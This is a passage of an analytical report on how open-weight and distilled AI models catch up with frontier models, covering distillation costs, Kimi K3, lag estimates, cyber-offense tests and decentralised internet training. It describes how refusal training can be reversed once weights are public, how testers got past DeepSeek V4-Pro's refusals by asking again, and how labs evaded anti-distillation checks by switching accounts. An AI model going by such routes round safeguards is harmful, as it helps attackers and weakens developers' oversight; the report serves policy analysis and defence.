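6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Training the student takes about 580 H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, or $1,200 at $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error, took 101,000 chip-hours and about 5.3 million attempts at problems. The student's developer avoids most of that work because the training examples already contain successful solutions.

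An outsider would also have to buy the examples. At the $2.20 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1, 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $9,500. At OpenAI's price for o1 they would cost $258,000, and OpenAI did not show customers o1's full reasoning. The real bill would be higher, because the buyer would also pay for the wrong answers it threw away. These sums exclude the pre-training of the Qwen models, which Alibaba had paid for.

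### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether distillation could let developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up with them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To make up for a gap like that, followers need a source of efficiency that helps them much more than it helps the leaders.

Ho does not expect followers to catch up through better research. The leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Followers can copy the leaders' methods, as a small academic group did when it came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months, but leaders can also copy followers' methods. Even a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime.

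Distillation is more promising because it helps followers most. In DeepSeek's experiment, the students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less for MATH. Ho thinks such narrow results exaggerate the benefit, so he also looked for models that had kept a broad range of abilities:

- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper limit.
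- GPT-5 mini may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, but people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. On some tests the smaller model does much worse.

From this, Ho tentatively concluded that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities a few-fold, and for narrow ones by much more, but probably not by enough to close a tenfold gap. The evidence is thin. One example concerns tokens and the other concerns parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Ho also wrote that the Qwen students had learned from R1's probabilities, whereas DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on generated text. If DeepSeek's description is right, the experiment is a better guide to what an outsider can do than Ho's account suggests.

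Even a partial saving in compute matters when leaders increase their training compute quickly. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, a tenfold gap shrinks to 2.5-fold. With the leaders' training compute growing fivefold a year, the follower's delay would fall from about 17 months to seven. This calculation ignores every other difference between the companies.

Ho sees limits to distillation and would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Developers may also be more likely to tune distilled models to popular tests. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do badly at recalling facts.

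The student's developer also needs to run its own reinforcement learning, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert notes that generating these attempts accounts for most of the computing cost of reinforcement learning, so the developer cannot avoid that cost by collecting a competitor's answers.

Beren, who develops models at Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that a teacher model's examples mainly give a student model enough skill to succeed at some tasks, after which reinforcement learning produces the large gains. A developer can do without the examples, since reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Beren also points out that Chinese companies could pay experts to write examples, as American companies do. He thinks they copy from models because it is cheaper, and that losing access to Claude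 would not slow them much.

These limits matter most to a company that wants to match the leaders at everything. Someone who needs one narrow skill can start from a free model and may get much of the benefit from a few billion tokens.

### Dangerous abilities can come along with the rest

Anthropic reported in September that a model distilled from Claude can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the exchanges used to train it contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributed this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on many kinds of task. Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the distilled model, so it may comply with requests that Claude refuses.

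Anthropic gave no test scores to support the claim, but DeepSeek's experiment offers some support for it. Only 10,124 of R1's examples, about 1.3 per cent, were in the science and engineering category, yet the students still did well for their size on GPQA. But the many mathematics examples may have helped with the physics questions, and answering exam questions is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

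A developer cannot stop others from copying a dangerous ability just by training its model to refuse questions about it, although refusals do make copying harder. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's solutions to computer-security challenges before releasing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that led Epoch AI's cyber index in October. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then turned to another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Strict safeguards at one company are of limited use if a competitor sells a similar model with weaker ones.

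### Is the lead shrinking?

Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the leaders' advantage is shrinking. In Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, he puts the best open models three to six months behind the best closed ones. He argues that much progress now comes from further training of existing models, which takes less time than pre-training a new one. He also thinks competitors will inevitably try to extract the best features of every new model.

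Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, agrees that distillation probably explains much of the followers' success, but he sees them staying about six months behind the frontier. He thinks popular tests make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, and he expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. The two accounts differ more about the trend than about the present gap. Under either one, defenders have well under a year to prepare for a new ability before a model that anyone can download has something similar.

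### What developers can do

Developers can check who their customers are and ban those who appear to be collecting training data. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns across accounts and requires some users to prove their identity. It has also tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because resellers often exploited the programmes meant for them. Honest members of those groups now face more obstacles, and the resellers can adapt. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to another.

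Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Claude now gives users only a summary of its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Lambert says data without the original reasoning would be very hard to train on. Hiding the reasoning also means that customers lose a way to check how a model reached its answer, and outside researchers lose material for their work. Researchers had built on the reasoning shown by Google's Gemini before Google hid it.

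A developer can also keep its strongest models for internal use or for selected customers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Restricting access is probably the most effective way to protect a particular model, but the developer gives up sales that could pay for the next one, and most customers go without the model's benefits. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling access to its models for use in other companies' software.

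Withholding the best model might not stop imitation. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and researchers sometimes get better results from a smaller one. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that restricting access would set Chinese developers back only temporarily. The restriction would hurt independent companies most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

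Restrictions on training with a model's outputs also affect American companies that obey them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, written from an investor's point of view, cites the American developer Thinking Machines, which used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its Inkling model. This was legal because Moonshot had released Kimi openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way. If Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, some of what Anthropic paid to develop may have reached an American competitor through a free Chinese model.

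## Kimi K3: when the developer gives the trained model away

A follower who trains on a stronger model's outputs still has to pay for pre-training and reinforcement learning. When a developer publishes a trained model's parameters, also called weights, everyone else can skip those costs too. The weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, so people who download it pay only to run the model and, if they choose, to adapt it.

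Moonshot has given away some of the most capable open-weight models of 2026. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the parameters on 27 July. According to Lv (2026), *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, the licence lets anyone modify the model, and Moonshot also released three pieces of its training software. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

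K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of similar size, followed in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists programming, 3D modelling and financial research as its main improvements. Moonshot says it cut hacking data from the model before publishing the parameters (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The parameters reached Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

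K3's size gives a rough estimate of what its final training run cost. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion to 50 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the compute rule gives 1.9 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and assumed price, that would cost about $30 million to $50 million. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $9 million on the same assumptions. Moonshot also had to pay for research and staff, while someone who downloads K3 pays for none of this.

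### What it costs to run and adapt

K3 does fairly little arithmetic for each token, but it needs a lot of memory because the router may send a token to any of its experts, so all of them must stay loaded. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so K3 needs at least 18 of them. Three standard servers with eight chips each would leave some room for the text it is processing.

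Renting those 24 chips costs about $66 an hour, or $1,600 a day, at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour. Buying them would cost roughly $770,000, based on SemiAnalysis' estimate for DeepSeek's servers. A criminal gang that has made money from ransomware could afford either.

Many users don't need their own chips, because hosting companies run open models and charge by the token. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared prices for one long attempt to break into a simulated network, which used 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, the attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting company can watch for abuse, but not when someone runs the model privately.

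Adapting K3 is also cheap compared with training it. One pass through a billion tokens of new text would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 500 chip-hours, and cost about $1,400 at the same rental price. Memory is again the harder problem. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes for each parameter they adjust, so adjusting all of K3 would take the memory of about 560 H100s. Developers can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters.

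The same techniques can remove safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the parameters can often reverse this training easily. AISI's testers had little need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which only occasionally refused a hacking task. They got past those refusals by asking again a few times.

### Two months behind, or seven

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, as a lag. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the level an open one has now.

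Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general ability. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The finding dates from late May, so it does not cover K3.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's parameters became public. K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

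AISI tested computer security skills on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI thinks would require about 20 hours of a human expert's time. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

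| Measured by | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | K3, at release | 95 days |
| Raschka | General | K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | K3.1 Pro, on 3 December | 93 days |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
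| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from timing. A published model doesn't improve, so its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. K3.1 Pro's parameters came out 100 days after K3's. By then K3 was about 195 days behind, and its lag over those 100 days had averaged about 145 days, or nearly five months. Other open models may have narrowed the gap. Even so, a lag of three months on release day is compatible with an average lag of four or five months.

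The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Tuning to popular tests may explain much of the difference. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 seemed not to lag at all on one public test, CyberGym, which measures how well models find known security flaws. It scored 84.5 per cent in Z.ai's own testing, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

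The evidence is mixed on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was less far behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI put its general ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The length of the task may matter more than its subject. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that closed models' remaining advantage is less in security knowledge than in continuing a long operation after setbacks.

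### A gap that opens and closes

Four writers at SemiAnalysis argue that a single trend line hides how the gap behaves. In their account, a leading company makes an advance, such as the first reasoning models, and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did, partly through distillation, and close the gap until the next advance. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and compare models in each with tests from that era:

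| Era | Early closed model | First open model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The time open models took to catch up roughly halved from each era to the next. If it halved again, they would match the next big advance in under two and a half months. But there are only three cases, and the open models did not all start equally far behind. The first open model of the early scaling era scored 36 points below its rival, while DeepSeek-R1 began only 12 points behind. Raschka's figures don't show a steady fall either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, closer than K3 was two years later.

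Cloutier and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the scores. K3 beat Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had it for months. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before its release. A model four months behind the public frontier can therefore be much further behind the leading companies' unreleased models.

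### When could an open model beat the hardest test?

AISI's tests provide a clear example of the kind of ability that worries defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended test network. AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

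GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

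OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open models stay six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as Epoch AI measured, one would match it between mid-May and mid-June 2027. AISI's wider range of four to seven months gives a date between mid-March and mid-June. These dates are extrapolations that neither organisation has made itself. GPT-6 Astra, which also solved the test, came out earlier, so counting from its release would give earlier dates.

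The results on The Last Ones suggest that a first success could come sooner. AISI and CAISI tested K3 in July, about three months after Mythos Preview's result, and it completed the network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the delay on Zero Energy were also three months, an open model would first succeed there in mid-February 2027. That model would probably fail most of the time, but an attacker who can pay for ten attempts may need only one success.

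Other evidence points to a longer wait. The same testers gave K3 a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never used one to run code of its choosing, which would let an attacker take over the target, while the best models did so with 20 on average. AISI also warned that the lag it measured did not predict how soon open models would repeat the unusually large jumps of April 2026. Another such jump seems to separate GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, from two models that always solved it.

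Developers' choices also affect the date. Besides Moonshot's cut in hacking data, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters to complete safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Removing data may protect against misuse better than training a model to refuse, because a user cannot simply restore the missing knowledge. A determined user could still train the model on hacking material from elsewhere, and a single less scrupulous developer could publish a model that already has the ability.

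### Models that fit on one graphics card

Renting 24 chips creates payment and account records. A smaller model can run on a computer someone already owns, so no cloud company can check who is running it.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are used for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's scale, while Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model six months earlier, scored 144.7. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the two models may not be exactly equal.

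If the one-year pattern holds, a home computer could run a model with the general ability of GPT-6.2 Astra by late 2027. Matching Astra's hacking ability might take longer, because small models lose more performance on tasks that need specialist knowledge, as the smaller models distilled from R1 did, and because long attacks leave many chances to make a mistake. Small models are a more immediate concern for misuse that needs only moderate skill, such as writing phishing messages or searching thousands of websites for common weaknesses.

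For these uses, neither the original training cost nor the cost of hardware is much of a barrier. Export controls don't help either, because the card is a consumer product and anyone can download the model.

### Attacks so far

Criminals have begun to use the AI tools available to them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026. It attributed their low cost largely to free attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Such software lets a model search for weaknesses and try them one after another. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

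The NCSC did not say how many of the attacks used open models and how many used stolen or resold access to closed ones, so the rise cannot be attributed to open release alone. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the agency thinks basic security would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. The attacks are also fairly easy to detect, though later software may be harder to spot. For now, AI is making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. A model that could beat something like Zero Energy would also threaten organisations with good basic security.

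### The lag as time to prepare

The lag matters to AISI because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers get a similar one without safeguards. Pilz and colleagues call this the "critical period", and open models make it much shorter than training costs alone would. At Anson Ho's rate, an attacker with $1 million would wait about 1.7 years to afford to train a model that now costs $100 million. An attacker who waits for an open model gets a similar one in four to seven months and doesn't need to know how to train it.

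Defenders have used some of this time to fix software flaws. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

But a fix protects people only once they install it. Suppose a company fixes a flaw the day a powerful closed model appears, and an open model matches that model four months later. If a hospital updates its computers every six months, there is a one in three chance that attackers will have the open model before the hospital has the fix.

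Fixes can even help attackers, because they reveal where the flaw was. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. So even an open model half a year behind the frontier can turn fixes into attacks when the defenders have better models.

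Defenders also cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, argues Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes his argument, including his expectation that attacks will grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, while a hospital could lose a great deal if its own agent crashed one of its servers. A few months therefore help defenders less than a comparison of the models suggests. They help most where a handful of companies can fix software and push updates to everyone automatically.

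### Should developers publish such models?

Open models have advantages, many of which AISI lists. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines without sending private data elsewhere. The developer cannot change or withdraw a model that a customer relies on, and researchers can study its inner workings, which some safety research requires. Open models also put downward pressure on prices. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the open model GLM-5.2.

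Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Cisco has released open models that look for flaws in code.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. He says hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can, and he thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. The main argument against release is that it is irreversible, because Moonshot cannot withdraw the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded or improve their safeguards.

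Publishing a model no more dangerous than the free ones already available gives an attacker little, and defenders and researchers still gain from it. The risk is greater when an open model is the first with a new dangerous ability, because everyone gets that ability at once instead of having to wait for it. The case for withholding a model is also stronger in biology than in computer security, for the reason Pilz and colleagues gave.

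The US debate over how to respond, including whether to ban some open models, intensified in June 2026. GLM-5.2 appeared to match Claude Opus 4.8's agentic abilities, and the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. The White House has since set up a voluntary review of the cyber risks of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web says it reportedly does not cover open ones. The July threat of sanctions against Moonshot was about the alleged copying of Claude, not the danger of giving K3 away.

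A ban would mainly affect those who obey it. American hosting companies could no longer offer the banned models, and American businesses would lose a cheap alternative to the leading developers. If the ban also covered American models, companies such as Amazon could not publish them. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, leads the American open models, but Raschka found it about three months behind K3.1 Pro. Stopping American releases would therefore do little to slow the spread of the most capable open models while Chinese companies keep publishing theirs.

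## INTELLECT-1 and later runs: training over the internet without a large data centre

If developers stopped publishing their models' parameters, anyone who wanted an unrestricted model would have to train one. A large training run has needed thousands of chips in one place, which few organisations have and which authorities can easily find. Since 2023 researchers have developed ways to train a single model on chips in many places, connected only by the internet.

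### Why the chips had to be together

In ordinary training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model. Each group processes different text and works out how every parameter should change. The groups must then exchange and average their results before starting the next step, which keeps all the copies identical. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, this happens several times a second.

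Links between servers in a data centre carry up to 3.2 terabits a second, as Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues note in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024). A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second, some 50,000 times less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what that would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers. One exchange, counting both sending and receiving, would take:

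2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 megabits a second ≈ 8 days

The run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last more than 5,000 years.

### Training alone, then comparing notes

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, relaxed this requirement. In their method, whose name is short for "distributed low-communication", each site trains its own copy alone for up to several hundred steps. The sites then calculate:

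shared change = average over all sites of (new parameters − starting parameters)

Every site applies the shared change, plus some momentum from earlier rounds, and starts the next round from the same point. The copies drift apart during each round, so the result is not quite the same as in ordinary training. But with eight sites, the model was as good as one trained the usual way, and the sites communicated 500 times less. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reports a similar result for a model with 150 million parameters, which had a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for ordinary training with the same amount of compute.

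### INTELLECT-1

The start-up Prime Intellect used the method in October and November 2024 to train a much larger model, INTELLECT-1, which had 10 billion parameters. It trained on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days. Thirty contributors lent servers in up to eight data centres on three continents. At most 14 servers with eight H100s each, or 112 chips, ran at once.

The links between the sites carried between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits a second. With ordinary training, each server would have had to send about 80 gigabytes after every step. That would have taken 21 minutes on the slowest links, while the step itself took 23 seconds. Prime Intellect had the servers exchange updates only once every 100 steps and rounded each number from 32 bits to 8. Together these changes reduced the data each server sent by a factor of 400, from 8 terabytes per 100 steps to 20 gigabytes.

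Jaghouar and colleagues measured how much efficiency the remaining communication cost:

| Location of servers | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent training | Chip utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

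At 36 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 47,000 chip-hours and cost $94,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Without the communication delays it would cost about $78,000, so spreading the chips across the world added roughly 20 per cent to the cost.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent on the MMLU exam. That put it between two models that Meta trained on the same amount of text in 2023, one with 7 billion parameters (35.1 per cent) and one with 13 billion (46.9 per cent).

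### The larger runs of 2025 and 2026

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they say is the largest training run over the internet. They trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. Prime Intellect had chosen its contributors, but anyone with suitable hardware could join this run. At least 70 participants did, with up to 20 contributing at a time.

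The sites exchanged updates every 30 steps, more often than in INTELLECT-1, but compressed them much further. Each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change took 14 bits, two for the value and 12 for its position, so the update was 146 times smaller than a full one. Together, the compression and the 30-step interval reduced the data by a factor of about 4,400 compared with a full exchange at every step. Each site saved the changes it had not sent and added most of them to its next update.

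Sites trained for 20 minutes and then paused for 70 seconds on average, so their chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. Lidin and colleagues report a download speed of no more than 500 megabits a second, but at that speed a site would need about ten minutes, far longer than the pause, to fetch 20 updates of 2 gigabytes each. They may have meant megabytes, which would make the links eight times as fast and far beyond most home connections.

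Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 per cent scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text, but it did worse on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so training over the internet had roughly caught up with a data-centre model that was almost three years old.

The compute figures in the table below come from the usual compute rule. The 2024 comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, which *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) reports Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens with 16,000 H100s. The other comparisons are with Grok 4, which was still the largest known run in July 2026.

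| Internet run | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Frontier run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 600 times as much |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times |

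More compute did not always produce a better model. Consilience 40B, from the company Nous Research, used about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing, in tests by Lidin and colleagues.

Groups without much money can also use public or donated computing. Apertus, a Swiss model trained on a public supercomputer, took 14 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, September 2026) announced an open model that would use 23 billion parameters per token and train on 18 trillion tokens. The training would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total, on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife.

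Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better than pre-training does, because each computer can generate attempts at problems on its own, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way over a network that anyone could join. More than 800 nodes contributed, according to Epoch AI, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a free model from Alibaba, so it did not have to pay for pre-training. The company went back to a conventional cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger model.

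### Memory, strangers and dropouts

With DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model the size of Covenant-72B takes about 1.15 terabytes of memory. This helps explain why each participant needed a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together have about 1.5 terabytes. A model as large as Kimi K3 would need hundreds of chips at every site.

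Splitting the model between sites avoids this problem. Each computer handles a few layers and passes its results to the next. Larger models suit this arrangement better, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data to send but quadruples the arithmetic. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B this way in 40 days. None of them held the complete model. But the approach is further behind in scale, since Pluralis-8B took less than half the compute of INTELLECT-1.

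An open run must also deal with participants who make mistakes, cheat or copy others' work to collect the reward. In Covenant-72B's run, a validator program applied some of the submitted updates to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved. It also assigned each participant text to train on. If an update helped more with other text than with the assigned text, the participant had probably not done the work and received a negative score. The software rescaled unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate the average. About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round, and the validator accepted about 17.

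Participants can also leave whenever they like. The INTELLECT-1 run once lost four of its 12 servers at the same time and had to go back to a saved copy of the model. Covenant-72B had fewer participants than planned, so its developers extended the training schedule partway through. Epoch AI thinks good engineering can solve such problems and does not expect slow connections to limit the size of these runs soon. It sees the supply of computing power as the main limit.

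### When could internet training catch up?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in decentralised training projects grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the largest internet runs would match the frontier around mid-2031.

The latest runs have grown more slowly than the 20-fold average. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 16 months later, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year. At that rate the gap would never close. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the 20-fold average depends partly on the years when these projects were tiny and easy to scale up.

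The networks are also small. Epoch AI put the speed of the largest at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. Covenant-72B was trained on that network, and its published settings imply a much lower speed. Twenty sites processed about 236 million tokens every 21 minutes, or 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is nearly 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects to judge how far such networks could grow. Volunteers for Folding@home, which simulates proteins, supplied 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at their peak, about 30 times the speed implied by Covenant-72B's settings. In 100 days that would be enough for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's. Bitcoin's mining machines are worth about $30 billion, which if spent on AI chips would buy roughly a gigawatt data centre, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But miners bought those machines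 because the network pays them, and nobody has shown that training a model can pay thousands of strangers as well.

Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculated that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If the pattern continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as an ordinary one. The penalty may be smaller for large models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer version of DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as models grew, although the largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters.

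Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Reaching a fixed level of ability is easier. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If the compute used in internet runs keeps growing fivefold a year and, as Anson Ho estimates, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, an internet run could match Grok 4 around the end of 2027. Anyone can already download a model at least as capable as Grok 4, so internet training would matter for misuse mainly if strong open models became scarce.

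### Money, access and visibility

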